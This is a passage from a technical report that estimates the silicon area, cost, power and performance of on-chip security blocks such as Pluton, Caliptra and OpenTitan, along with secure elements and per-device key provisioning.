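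Microsoft's *Pluton Security Processor ROM* (2024) describes in more detail the version in AMD's Ryzen 6000 series, which uses an ARM Cortex-R4 core. Code in ROM checks the firmware's elliptic-curve signature before the core can run it. All Ryzen 6000 chips contain Pluton. At start-up the PC loads Pluton's firmware from the motherboard's flash, and Windows can then replace it with a newer version. Since 2024, Microsoft has written the central part of this firmware for new AMD and Intel chips in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to Microsoft's 2019 data, such errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogued in its products.

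Microsoft now lists Pluton in these processors:

| Chipmaker | Processors with Pluton |
|---|---|
| AMD | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000 and 9000, and Ryzen AI |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V, Core Ultra Series 3 and Core Series 3 |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 and Snapdragon X |

Intel's Core Ultra Series 2 chips run Pluton on a block called the Partner Security Engine, while the Snapdragon X runs Pluton's functions as secure apps on Qualcomm's own Secure Processing Unit. The Snapdragon X may therefore have no separate Pluton circuit to measure.

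A PC maker can use Pluton as the computer's TPM or alongside a discrete one. Sakib states that Pluton doesn't control or intercept code on the main processor cores, so, like other TPMs, it could support attestation but couldn't enforce a licence by itself.

### Two misleading measurements

Chip analysts can dissolve a chip's packaging, photograph the silicon and measure its blocks, but they then have to work out what each block does. In 2013, one guess about the Secure Enclave was badly wrong.

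The analysis firm Chipworks photographed the A7, the iPhone 5s's main chip, and found a large block of SRAM that the A6 lacked. It estimated the capacity at 3 MB and suggested that the block might be the Secure Enclave. MacRumors' *A Closer Look at Apple's A7 Chip from the iPhone 5s* quoted the firm's warning that its labels were "best guesses" made without tracing the circuits, but the headline of iDownloadBlog's *Inside Apple's A7* presented the 3 MB as fact.

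A month later, AnandTech's *An Update on Apple's A7* gave a different explanation. It reported how long one processor core took to read data sets of different sizes. Reads from data sets between 1 MB and 4 MB were noticeably faster than reads from main memory, so the core was evidently using the SRAM block as a 4 MB cache. Smith (2014), in *Chipworks Disassembles Apple's A8 SoC*, confirmed that the block served both the main processor and the graphics processor.

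The mistake would have made the memory's estimated cost about a thousand times too high. Smith gives the size of one memory cell on the A7 as 0.12 µm², so the bare cells for 4 MB would take up 4 mm², or 4% of the chip. At the 28 nm price of 8.3 cents per mm², that is at least 33 cents of silicon. The 4,096 bytes that Mandt and colleagues found would cost about 0.03 cents.

The T2 chip, which Apple added to its Intel-based Macs starting in 2017, is misleading in another way. People often think of it as a security chip, but it measures 9.6 by 10.8 mm, or 104 mm², on a 16 nm process, according to the industry site SemiWiki. At prices between those for 28 nm and 7 nm, the silicon would cost $9 to $17. The package also contains 1 GB of memory.

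Most of that area has little to do with the enclave. The T2 also controls the Mac's storage and speeds up video encoding. Its four-core main processor, copied from the iPhone's A10 chip, takes up 17.4 mm², and it appears to have three graphics cores of 1.2 mm² each. Subtracting these leaves 83 mm², which is too large to be a useful upper limit on the enclave's size. SemiWiki suggests that Apple reused the oversized processor because a redesign would have cost more than the extra silicon. Anyone adding security circuits to a chip that sells in modest numbers could face the same choice.

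Evidence from later chips hasn't settled the question. Tom's Hardware reported that at least a third of the layout of the M1, Apple's first Mac processor, could not be identified. TechInsights sells a report on the M1 with a table of block sizes, which may include the enclave's. *XBOX SERIES X SoC* (Paternoster, Maki and colleagues, 2021) shows the console's security processor, a relative of Pluton, as a box in a diagram, but gives an area only for the whole chip.

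### An estimate from the parts

Pluton's size can be estimated from the MediaTek MT3620, a Wi-Fi microcontroller and the first chip for Azure Sphere, Microsoft's attempt to secure small connected devices. Stiles's *The Hardware Security Platform Behind Azure Sphere* lists the parts of its Pluton block as a 200 MHz ARM Cortex-M4 core, 128 KB of working memory, 64 KB of ROM, 4 kilobits of fuses and the cryptography engines.

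Cutress (2018) notes in *Hot Chips 2018* that the MT3620 is a 40 nm chip with about 300 million transistors, most of them in SRAM. That total is plausible, because at six transistors per bit the memories in Stiles's diagram would need about 250 million. Pluton's 128 KB of SRAM accounts for 6.3 million. Adding roughly half a million for the ROM and 1.2 million for an assumed 300,000 logic gates, the block would have about 8 million transistors, or just under 3% of the chip's total. The same block would make up 0.05% of the 15.3 billion transistors in the Xbox Series X chip.

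The cost at each node follows from the gate, memory and wafer figures used for the 10,000-gate block. The 40 nm column assumes a wafer price of $4,300, between the prices for 65 nm and 28 nm:

| A block like the MT3620's Pluton | 90 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, including ROM (mm²) | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | at most 0.25 |
| Logic (mm²) | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Silicon cost (cents) | 19 | 6 | 3.5 | about 4 |

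The weakest number here is the gate count, a guess set at about 20 times that of the minimal 32-bit core described by Harris and colleagues to leave room for a larger core and several engines. It can be checked against the published gate counts of the open designs Caliptra and OpenTitan. Doubling the gate count would raise the cost at 40 nm by about 40%, but would hardly affect it at 7 nm, where memory takes up almost all the area. The memory figures are a little high because ROM is denser than SRAM.

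The Pluton blocks in PC chips may have more memory, but Microsoft doesn't publish the amount. A megabyte would cost at most 22 cents at 7 nm, far less than the $1–3 for a discrete TPM. In a cheap microcontroller made at 90 nm, however, the block would be almost four times the size of an entire 1 mm² chip, and its silicon would cost 19 cents, or 38% of the price of a 50-cent microcontroller.

Apple's approach needs less memory on the chip, but microcontrollers can't easily copy it because they usually have no large external memory to use. If the Secure Enclave had a million gates, they would cost about 0.7 cents at 7 nm, so the separate storage component probably costs much more than the enclave's logic.

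No power figure for Pluton alone seems to be public. The entire MT3620 chip uses up to 600 milliwatts, or about 200 with the Wi-Fi off, and 7 microwatts in its deepest sleep. A coin cell could power it for almost 11 years in that sleep state, but for little more than three hours at 200 milliwatts. Its designers intended it for devices that plug into the wall.

### Azure Sphere and the price of security

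The idea behind Azure Sphere came from *The Seven Properties of Highly Secure Devices (1st Edition)*, a 2017 paper by Microsoft researchers. It argues that makers of price-sensitive devices invest too little in security, leaving their customers and society exposed. Its seven requirements are a hardware root of trust, several layers of defence, a small amount of trusted code, separate compartments for software, certificates in place of passwords, automatic updates and failure reports.

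Microsoft's Project Sopris researchers thought that security circuits that took up too much die area would be too expensive for many products, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsoft Project Sopris securing low cost internet connected devices*. Neowin's *Microsoft's Project Sopris aims to secure low-cost IoT devices* reports that they tested their approach by having MediaTek's MT7687 revised into a secure prototype. They concluded from the results that even the most price-sensitive devices should soon be redesigned. But the MT7687 was already a Wi-Fi microcontroller, so the experiment is weak evidence about much simpler chips that cost a few cents.

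When the product that followed, Azure Sphere, went on general sale in February 2020, the chip cost a little under $8.65, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft Azure Sphere launches in general availability*. Microsoft's *Azure Sphere* gives a maximum price of $8.95 for the MT3620AN. The one-time price covered the chip, its licences, the operating system with updates, and an online security service. Microsoft sold these only together, so the cost of the security hardware can't be worked out from the price. The estimated 6 cents of Pluton silicon is less than 1% of the total.

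Other parts of the security design needed much more silicon. To keep programs in separate compartments, Azure Sphere requires a processor with a memory management unit, which most cheap microcontrollers lack. The MT3620 therefore has a 500 MHz Cortex-A7, a type of core more common in phones, and 4 MB of memory for a Linux-based operating system and the customer's software. At 40 nm, that memory alone would take up nearly 11 mm² and cost about 77 cents, more than ten times as much as Pluton. Some customers would have wanted a powerful processor anyway, but a maker of simple sensors would be paying for it mainly for the security.

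Azure Sphere's online service also provides a working example of attestation that expires. According to Microsoft, a device that proves it is running approved software receives a certificate valid for about a day. If the check fails, the device can connect only to the security service, to download a software update. The certificate is a renewable licence to use the network, but the processor still runs without it.

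Such a system works only as long as somebody runs the servers. In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would retire Azure Sphere, saying that customers could now buy secure microcontrollers from many suppliers. The MT3620 reached the end of its life on 31 July 2026. Existing devices will receive updates and certificates until 31 July 2031, so a chip bought in the final weeks gets only five years of support. After that, devices will no longer be able to attest, which will affect their connections to Microsoft's cloud and other online services. Manufacturers that want their products to keep working will have to redesign them around another chip.

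## Caliptra and OpenTitan: open designs with published gate counts

Two open-source projects publish the size of their security circuits, while Apple and Microsoft don't. Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into data-centre processors, and OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a complete security chip. Each has at least 2 million gates of logic, well over a hundred times as many as a minimal 32-bit processor core. At 28 nm, the silicon would cost roughly 16 to 21 cents. A large part of the area protects against attackers with physical access to the chip.

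### What each design is for

Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 (Bryankel of Microsoft, *Caliptra 2.1*, 2025). SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* suggests that Microsoft and Google wanted different roots of trust in their suppliers' chips, and that AMD brought them together on one design. The designers kept the first version small. It identifies the chip, records which firmware the chip starts, and signs reports about that firmware, leaving updates and repairs to other parts of the server.

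Caliptra derives its keys by a method called DICE. At each stage of start-up, it computes

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of the next program)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which nobody can run backwards. A modified program gets a different secret, so it can't sign as the original. Each stage also certifies the next stage's key, and a remote server can follow these certificates back to the manufacturer.

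CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra, describes a later, larger version of the design in its *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025). This version adds a second processor, controllers for the fuses and the chip's life cycle, and an interface for loading firmware at start-up. It also has output wires that let the chip's other processors run firmware once Caliptra has authenticated it. A licensing scheme could use these wires, but would still need a licensing counter.

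OpenTitan was inspired by Titan M, Google's security chip for Pixel phones. lowRISC, a British non-profit, leads the project and sent OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip for manufacture in 2023. The chip has its own processor, memory, flash storage and ports, so it is more like a discrete TPM than like Caliptra.

### Where Earl Grey's gates go

OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) give a total of 4,336 kGE. Logic accounts for 2,470 kGE, and macros, which are ready-made blocks such as memories and connection pads, for 1,867 kGE. The largest parts and the main security circuits are:

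| Part of Earl Grey | Size (kGE) |
|---|---|
| Main working memory | 740 |
| Connection pads | 551 |
| SHA-3 hashing engine | 473 |
| One-time-programmable memory and its controller | 403 |
| Public-key engine | 392 |
| Random-number circuits | 283 |
| Processor | 263 |
| AES engine | 113 |
| Key manager | 87 |
| Alarm handler | 78 |
| SHA-256 hashing engine | 33 |

Serial ports, USB and other input and output circuits take about another 520 kGE. A block inside a larger chip could omit the pads and most of these circuits.

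The total is probably too low for a finished chip. It counts the flash array as zero, and the design missed its timing target on the main clock, so some gates may have to be replaced with larger, faster ones.

These figures also let us check the estimate for Pluton in the MediaTek MT3620, which assumed 300,000 gates of logic. Earl Grey's processor, AES, SHA-256, public-key and random-number circuits do similar jobs, and their logic adds up to 920,000 gate equivalents. If Pluton's circuits are as well protected as Earl Grey's, its silicon would cost about 11 cents instead of 6 at 40 nm, and 32 cents instead of 19 at 90 nm.

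### Why protection makes a circuit larger

The power a chip draws depends slightly on the bits it is processing. In power analysis, an attacker records the power draw over thousands of encryptions and tests guesses about the key against the recordings, often one byte at a time.

Masking is the usual defence. The circuit splits each secret bit x into two shares, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is random and x = x₁ ⊕ x₂. (The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, or XOR.) Either share alone reveals nothing about x. To XOR two secret bits, the circuit handles each pair of shares separately, which merely doubles the logic. An AND is harder, because it mixes the shares:

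x AND y = x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂

Adding up these four products directly would expose the answer. The circuit therefore brings in a fresh random bit r and produces the answer in two shares:

first share = x₁y₁ ⊕ (x₁y₂ ⊕ r)

second share = x₂y₂ ⊕ (x₂y₁ ⊕ r)

The random bit cancels when the shares are combined. The single AND gate has become four ANDs and four XORs, which take up about ten times the area. Designers usually also add registers to stop signals from combining too early and briefly leaking the secret.

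Earl Grey's masked AES engine takes 113 kGE. An unprotected engine of similar width might take 15–30 kGE, though this is a rough estimate from typical designs, not an OpenTitan result. Masking and other protection therefore probably make the engine four to eight times as large. At 90 nm the protected engine would cost 2.4 cents.

Masking also slows encryption. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the masked engine needs 72 clock cycles to encrypt 16 bytes with a 256-bit key. AES has 14 rounds at that key length, so each round takes about five cycles, compared with the single cycle an unmasked engine can achieve.

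Masking SHA-3 takes an especially large amount of circuitry because every round performs an AND for each of 1,600 bits. Earl Grey's masked SHA-3 engine is 14 times the size of its unmasked SHA-256 engine, although part of that difference comes from the algorithms themselves. Masking also uses up random bits quickly, which helps explain the 283 kGE of random-number circuits.

Other defences protect against glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the voltage or clock to make the processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. Earl Grey runs a second copy of its processor core and raises an alarm if their results differ. The alarm handler alone is more than five times the size of a minimal 32-bit core.

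Caliptra relies on redundant logic too. Synthesis software normally removes duplicate gates because they make no difference while the chip is working properly, so CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* requires chipmakers to mark these gates to be kept. Caliptra's main memories also store seven check bits with every 32 bits of data, so they need 22% more capacity.

A licence check doesn't need masking, because the chip verifies the licence with a public key and there is no secret for power analysis to reveal. It still needs glitch protection, because one skipped instruction could make the chip accept a forged licence. Attestation needs both, because it signs with a secret key.

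### What Microsoft means by a gate

Bryankel puts the full Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 gates, with about 62% in cryptographic engines and the circuits that store and move keys. The equivalent share of Earl Grey's logic is 52%.

Bryankel doesn't define "gate", and these gates are probably not gate equivalents. If they were, the subsystem's bare logic would occupy only 0.044 mm² at 7 nm, but the logic of the much simpler Caliptra 1.0 takes 0.089 mm² on what is probably a similar process.

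Bryankel's figure more likely counts library cells, which range from a single NAND gate to storage elements several times as large. The *Caliptra Integration Specification* reports 1,559,238 cells for the version 2.0 core, within about 5% of that figure. The average cell covers 0.11 µm², about the area of four NAND gates at 7 nm. By that conversion, the full subsystem has about 6.5 million GE of logic. The true number may be a third lower, because real gates are probably larger than the 0.027 µm² used here.

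CHIPS Alliance and its later specifications give areas for three versions of the core:

| Caliptra core | Logic (mm²) | Memory (mm²) | Total (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | 0.089 | 0.240 | 0.337 |
| 1.1 (2024) | 0.094 | 0.240 | 0.342 |
| 2.0 (2025) | 0.172 | 0.319 | 0.491 |

The first two totals include a little area for other macros, and the version 2.0 figures leave out the ROM. None of the specifications states the manufacturing process, but the memory density in version 1.0 is consistent with a process of around 7 nm. A block diagram from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, shows three 128 KB memories and a 32 KB ROM in that version. With check bits, that is about 500 KB in 0.24 mm², or 2.7 times the density assumed for 28 nm.

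An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra would take well under 1 mm² at 7 nm, and the published areas support this. With room for wiring, version 1.0 takes 0.38 mm² and version 2.0 takes 0.58 mm². The project's own specification for version 2.0 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) is too optimistic in giving the size as "about a quarter of a square millimeter". The version 2.0 core is about twice that size even before wiring.

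### The cost of post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that today's chips use. Unlike software, the circuits and fused keys that depend on these signatures are hard to replace. Caliptra 2.0 therefore added ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, and version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a related standard for exchanging keys.

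Both run on an engine called Adam's Bridge. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives its area as 0.1096 mm² at 5 nm, with 0.086 mm² for logic and 0.0236 mm² for memory. This is about 3 million GE, roughly as much logic as all of Caliptra 1.0. The memories listed in the specification add up to about 58 KB, more than many cheap microcontrollers have in total. ML-DSA needs so much space because it works on large arrays of polynomials with 256 coefficients each, and the engine also has to mask the secret ones.

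From version 1.1 to 2.0, Caliptra's logic grew by 0.078 mm², or 83%, and its memory by 0.079 mm², or a third. The growth in logic is close to the size of Adam's Bridge, so post-quantum cryptography probably accounts for most of it. But according to CHIPS Alliance, version 2.0 also gained elliptic-curve key exchange, a data-transfer engine and new debugging controls. Most of the extra memory must serve other purposes, since Adam's Bridge needs only 0.0236 mm² of memory. A change of process between the versions may hide some further growth.

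OpenTitan could add the same algorithms with far less silicon. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* describes an extension to Earl Grey's public-key engine that lets it use the chip's existing SHA-3 engine directly. The changes add less than 12% to the public-key engine's cell count and less than 2% to Earl Grey's, and make the algorithms six to nine times faster than on the unmodified engine. Twelve per cent of the public-key engine's logic is about 36 kGE, which would cost 0.8 cents at 90 nm, compared with about 71 cents for Adam's Bridge.

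That comparison exaggerates the saving, because Adam's Bridge is a self-contained, protected engine built for speed, while the extensions rely on circuits that Earl Grey already has. Still, a designer who can accept slower signatures doesn't need 3 million extra gates. A chip that only verifies licences could use even fewer gates by leaving out key generation, signing and masking.

### Both designs in square millimetres and cents

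The same gate, memory and wafer figures as before give these estimates:

| | 90 nm | 28 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl Grey, without pads or flash | 14 mm², 70 cents | 1.9 mm², 16 cents | at most 0.6 mm², 10 cents |
| Caliptra 1.0 | 20 mm², $1.03 | 2.5 mm², 21 cents | 0.38 mm², 6 cents |
| Caliptra 2.1 subsystem, logic only | 27 mm², $1.37 | 3.7 mm², 31 cents | 0.27 mm², 4 cents |
| Adam's Bridge alone | 14 mm², 71 cents | 1.9 mm², 16 cents | 0.16 mm², 3 cents |

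Earl Grey's numbers are more reliable because OpenTitan publishes gate equivalents. The Caliptra and Adam's Bridge estimates for older nodes depend on converting areas from modern processes and could be a third too high. The row for the 2.1 subsystem leaves out memory because each chipmaker chooses how much to include.

Ciani and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bologna, provide an independent check on Earl Grey's size. They laid out a modified version as part of a larger chip at 22 nm, where it took 1.7 mm² of the chip's 7.28 mm². About 35% of this was the flash controller, including ordinary memory that stood in for flash, which leaves 1.1 mm² for the rest. Scaling OpenTitan's gate counts to 22 nm and removing the parts that the team replaced gives almost the same figure, a closer match than expected from such a rough method.

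The Bologna version isn't ready for use in products. The team left out the analogue sensors that detect tampering, replaced the fuses with fixed ROM, and used a simple pseudo-random circuit where a product would need true randomness. Even with these simplifications, OpenTitan was the largest part of the chip, and Ciani and colleagues judged it too big for low-area designs without further cuts. They suggest shrinking the flash and removing the public-key engine, which took 11% of OpenTitan's area. The processor could then run RSA in software, but more slowly.

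Either core would add at most about 10 cents of silicon to a PC or phone chip at 7 nm, compared with $1–3 for a discrete TPM. But at 90 nm, Earl Grey would be 14 times the size of an entire 1 mm² microcontroller. Caliptra has met its timing requirements at 40 nm, but only at 100 MHz, a quarter of its speed on newer processes.

### How fast the cryptography runs

Parisi, Musa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Performance of OpenTitan*, simulated Earl Grey as part of a larger chip. They counted the clock cycles it needed to process 4 KB of data and compared them with software on the chip's main processor. Ciani and colleagues later improved the way data reaches the engines:

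| Clock cycles per byte, data in main memory | SHA-256 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the main processor | about 87 | about 200 |
| Original Earl Grey | 7.9 | 16.2 |
| Improved version | 3.4 | 7.8 |

The original hashing engine was idle most of the time because Earl Grey's small processor had to fetch every word of data itself, and each read from main memory took about 23 cycles. Parisi and colleagues found that SHA-256 ran at only 16% of the engine's potential speed. Ciani and colleagues shortened the delays inside Earl Grey and added a small memory for the engines and a circuit that copies data without the processor's help. These two additions took up less than 5% of OpenTitan's area.

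This makes a noticeable difference at start-up. At 100 MHz, the original version would take about 79 milliseconds to hash a megabyte of firmware, and the improved one about 34. A hashing circuit that handled one byte every cycle would take 10. An estimate of start-up delay based only on an engine's specification could therefore be too low by a factor of eight.

The advantage over software is also smaller in time than in cycles, because the Bologna chip's main processor had a target speed of 900 MHz and OpenTitan only 500 MHz. At those speeds, the original version's elevenfold advantage in SHA-256 cycles becomes about sixfold in time.

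The closest result for signatures is RSA decryption, which uses the same secret-key calculation. With a 1,024-bit key, Parisi and colleagues measured about 23,300 cycles per byte, or 3 million cycles in total. That would take 30 milliseconds at 100 MHz and 6 milliseconds at 500 MHz. Microsoft's code on Pluton took 51 milliseconds to produce an RSA signature with a key of this length, including communication with the PC. A 1,024-bit key is too short for new products, and longer keys take considerably more time.

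Neither Bologna study measured power. OpenTitan's synthesis report estimates that Earl Grey uses 77.3 milliwatts in operation, including 0.03 milliwatts of leakage. The software calculated this from the design, so a real chip could differ a good deal. At that power, the RSA operation at 100 MHz would use about 2.3 millijoules. A coin cell could run the chip for less than nine hours, or supply the leakage alone for two and a half years.

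### Does Caliptra slow down the rest of the chip?

CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra "cannot yield a measurable impact on system efficiency", because it works during start-up and upgrades. This is convincing for ordinary programs, since Caliptra has its own processor and memory, and the main processor doesn't have to wait for it on each instruction or memory access. According to the Hot Chips slides, version 1.0 could only respond to requests from the rest of the chip. Version 2.0 can start its own data transfers, which might occasionally compete with other traffic, but it needs them mainly to load firmware.

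CHIPS Alliance says that Caliptra boots and creates its chain of keys in less than 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz, which is up to 80 million cycles. Few people would notice this in a server that takes minutes to start. At the 100 MHz that Caliptra reached at 40 nm, the same work could take 0.8 seconds. A battery-powered sensor that switched off completely between readings would have to repeat this work every time it woke. If it woke once a minute and the block drew as much power as Earl Grey, start-up alone would drain a coin cell in about four weeks.

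The specification also predicts that millions of Caliptra blocks will "consume mere Joules per year", which can't be right if it means their combined use. Earl Grey's estimated leakage is about 950 joules a year per chip. Caliptra would probably leak at least as much, because it has a similar amount of logic and the integration rules forbid chipmakers from cutting its power while the rest of the chip is on. At the 28 nm leakage rate given by Harris and colleagues, the figure would be about 86,000 joules.

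The claim is more plausible for start-up alone. Two hundred milliseconds at 77 milliwatts is 15 millijoules, or 5 to 6 joules a year for a server that restarts every day. Even 86,000 joules is 24 watt-hours, which costs less than a cent. A server drawing several hundred watts uses that much in a few minutes.

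## Secure elements and the cost of giving each device a key

A manufacturer that can't fit a security block into its main chip can buy similar functions as a separate part for about 50 cents. Either way, each device also needs its own key and certificate to prove its identity. These cost a few cents per device for a million devices, but can cost tens of cents or more per device for 10,000. For a small on-chip block, the key and certificate cost several times as much as the block's silicon.

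### A secure element for about 50 cents

The ATECC608C, from the American chipmaker Microchip, is a typical cheap secure element. It stores up to 16 keys or certificates, makes and checks elliptic-curve signatures, generates random numbers, and has two counters that only go up. According to Microchip's *ATECC608C*, the 8-pin versions cost 49–55 cents each in September 2026 for orders of 5,000 or more, and 73–83 cents for a single chip. A discrete TPM probably costs two to six times as much. But a secure element would still double the cost of the chips in a product built around a 50-cent microcontroller.

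Larger orders reduce the list price only slightly. Findchips' *atecc608b-mahcz-t price and stock* shows a distributor charging 70.0 cents each for the older ATECC608B in orders of 15,000 and 67.6 cents in orders of 120,000. A company that needed millions would negotiate privately and probably pay less.

A low-priced chip can still offer strong protection. Microchip's *ATECC608C-TNGTLS CryptoAuthentication Data Sheet* (2023) reports that an independent laboratory tested one version of the chip with methods developed for smart cards and gave it the highest rating, "JIL High".

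The chip also uses very little power. It typically draws 30 nA when asleep, or about a tenth of a microwatt at 3.3 volts. Infineon's TPMs draw roughly 4,000 times as much current on standby. Even the bare 10,000-gate block at 90 nm leaks 200 times as much power, because that estimate assumes the block stays switched on. The sleeping chip would take centuries to drain a coin cell, which would lose its charge on its own before then.

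A signature probably takes about a tenth of a second and draws around 15 mA. On those assumptions, it uses 5 millijoules, as much as the chip uses in 14 hours of sleep. A device that signed once an hour would take about 50 years to use up a coin cell's energy.

Microchip's *Cryptographic Operation* claims that the ATECC608B's hardware performs public-key operations 10 to 1,000 times faster than software on standard microprocessors. That may be true of small 8-bit microcontrollers. But good software on a fast 32-bit microcontroller can sign in less than a tenth of a second, so the chip's main benefit there is better protection for the key.

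A more serious limitation for governance is that the secure element can prove its own identity but can't verify on its own which program the microcontroller is running. Microchip supports secure boot, in which the microcontroller sends a hash of its program and the secure element checks the manufacturer's signature on that hash. But an owner who can replace the microcontroller's start-up code can make it ignore the result, or send the hash of an approved program while running another. The microcontroller therefore still needs start-up code that nobody can change. An owner could also unsolder the secure element and move it to another board.

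### How far mass production lowers the price

Banks and phone companies buy payment-card and SIM chips by the billion, so the prices of these chips should indicate how cheap tamper resistance can get. Those prices are mostly private, but the smart-card study puts the cost of making a 10 mm² chip at €0.60, which is more than Microchip charges for the ATECC608C. The smart-card chip is probably much larger, because a payment card has to run its own programs, while the ATECC608C has a fixed set of commands and only 10 kilobits of permanent memory.

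Shrinking the chip lowers its cost only up to a point. At the same cost per mm², the silicon for a 2 mm² chip would cost €0.07 instead of €0.37. Testing at €0.15 and packaging at €0.08 would bring the total to €0.30. Those two costs total €0.23 however small the chip is, although a factory can reduce the testing cost by testing more chips at once.

At high volume, design and certification can add almost nothing to the cost of each chip, but every chip still has to be tested and packaged, which sets a minimum cost. The ATECC608C already sells for less than twice that minimum. If a government required a secure element in every connected device, a price of 30–40 cents would be plausible, but not 5 cents.

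### Space on the board

Microchip's *Product Identification System* lists the smallest standard ATECC608C package as 2 by 3 mm and 0.6 mm high. With clearance and a capacitor to steady its supply, the part needs perhaps 15 mm² of circuit board. The larger 8-pin package needs about 30 mm² for the chip alone. Nearly all thermostats would have room for the chip, but an earbud might not.

The chip also needs a connection to the microcontroller. One version uses a single data wire, and another uses a standard two-wire bus that it can share with sensors and other parts. An eight-pin microcontroller may have no spare pins.

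Placing a small part on a board costs roughly a cent at high volume, so two placements, the capacitor and the extra board area might together add 2–4 cents. That brings the total for a blank secure element to about 55 cents.

### How a factory gives a chip its key

The ATECC608C leaves Microchip's factory blank unless the buyer pays for a version with keys already loaded. Somebody has to provision a blank chip, just as somebody has to load a key stored inside a microcontroller.

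First, either the chip or a guarded computer in the factory generates a private key. Injecting a key from the computer suits chips without a good random-number circuit, but a thief who broke into that computer might get the keys for every chip in a production run.

The chip then stores the private key in fuses, flash or other permanent memory. Next, the factory sends the public key to a certificate authority, which signs a certificate confirming who owns the key. In Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different companies work together, this certificate is called a Device Attestation Certificate. According to Google, it contains the device's public key, the issuer's name, a serial number, and codes for the manufacturer and product. It can be valid indefinitely.

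The factory writes the certificate into the device and records it in a database alongside the serial number. A regulator who wanted a register of chips could start with this database. Storing the records costs almost nothing, because even at several kilobytes per device, the records for a million devices would fit on a cheap memory stick.

Finally, the factory locks the chip by setting bits that prevent anyone from reading or replacing the private key. It usually also closes the debugging port that engineers use during development. These changes are often permanent, so a chip locked with the wrong data may have to be thrown away.

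The chipmaker doesn't have to do all this. Espressif, a Chinese maker of Wi-Fi microcontrollers, offers three ways to provision Matter devices. It can load the keys and certificates in its own factory, supply a tool that downloads certificates on the customer's production line, or send certificates over the internet to devices that people already own.

A government could use the last method to add attestation to devices after sale, without factory work. But each device needs a trustworthy way to identify itself before it receives its new identity. Hackers who already control a device may be able to get a genuine certificate for it.

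### One second on the tester

Provisioning takes time on a production line. If it happens on the machine that tests the chips, the cost is

extra cost per chip = extra seconds × hourly rate ÷ 3,600 ÷ number of chips tested at once

Testers range from simple programming stations to machines that cost millions of dollars. If a tester and the equipment that moves the chips together cost $100 an hour, each second of testing costs 2.8 cents when chips are tested one at a time. That's 13 times the cost of the silicon in a 10,000-gate block at 90 nm. Testing sixteen chips at once would reduce the cost to 0.17 cents per chip, slightly less than the silicon.

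The assumed rate seems reasonable compared with the smart-card study. The study's €0.15 for testing would pay for about six seconds at that rate if chips were tested one at a time.

The cost of generating a key on the chip depends heavily on the algorithm. An elliptic-curve private key is essentially a random number, so a small chip can generate one in about a tenth of a second, which costs 0.3 cents. The discrete TPMs tested by Raj and colleagues took an average of 4.5 to 15.4 seconds to create an RSA key. That would cost 13–43 cents on a tester that handled one chip at a time, which gives manufacturers a good reason to inject RSA keys instead of generating them on the chip.

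### Fuses, flash or manufacturing variation

Fuses are the simplest permanent store for a key. The factory blows some of them, and the pattern of blown and intact fuses encodes the key. If each fuse and the transistor that blows it occupy 40 µm², a 256-bit key needs about 0.01 mm². An attacker with enough time and a good microscope might read the pattern.

Many microcontrollers already have flash memory, so storing a 32-byte key there costs almost nothing. Anyone who can read or rewrite that memory can copy or replace the key, so the chip needs a way to lock it. Espressif ships its pre-provisioned modules with the flash encrypted, but the encryption key has to be stored elsewhere, usually in fuses. Adding flash to a chip that has none costs much more, because it requires extra manufacturing steps for the whole wafer.

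A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from manufacturing variation. The most common kind uses SRAM. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The pattern differs from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time a given chip powers on.

"Nearly the same" isn't good enough for a cryptographic key, in which a single wrong bit ruins everything. At the factory, the chip therefore reads its start-up pattern r, picks a random key k, and calculates

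helper data = r ⊕ C(k)

where C(k) is the key encoded with extra bits that allow error correction. Later, the chip reads a slightly different pattern r′ and combines it with the helper data:

r′ ⊕ helper data = C(k) ⊕ (r ⊕ r′)

The right-hand side is the encoded key with a few flipped bits, one for each cell that changed. The decoder corrects them and recovers k. If the start-up pattern is random enough, the helper data reveals too little for an attacker to find the key, so the chip can keep that data in ordinary memory. The key doesn't exist while the power is off, which makes it harder to find under a microscope.

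A PUF for a 256-bit key might need 1 KB of SRAM and 10,000 gates for error correction. With the 90 nm costs used throughout and the same $100-an-hour tester, handling one chip at a time, rough estimates for the three methods are:

| At 90 nm | Fuses | Existing flash | SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added area (mm²) | 0.01 | almost none | 0.055 |
| Silicon cost (cents) | 0.05 | almost none | 0.28 |
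| Test time (milliseconds) | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Test cost (cents) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

A cautious manufacturer might also test each PUF at high and low temperatures, because more cells change their starting values in extreme conditions. These tests could easily take longer than everything else in the table.

The circuits around the key can cost much more than the key's own storage. Earl Grey's one-time-programmable memory and controller take up 403 kGE, which would cost 6–8 cents at 90 nm. The memory holds much more than one key, and the controller encrypts the contents and checks them for tampering.

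### What companies pay for keys and certificates

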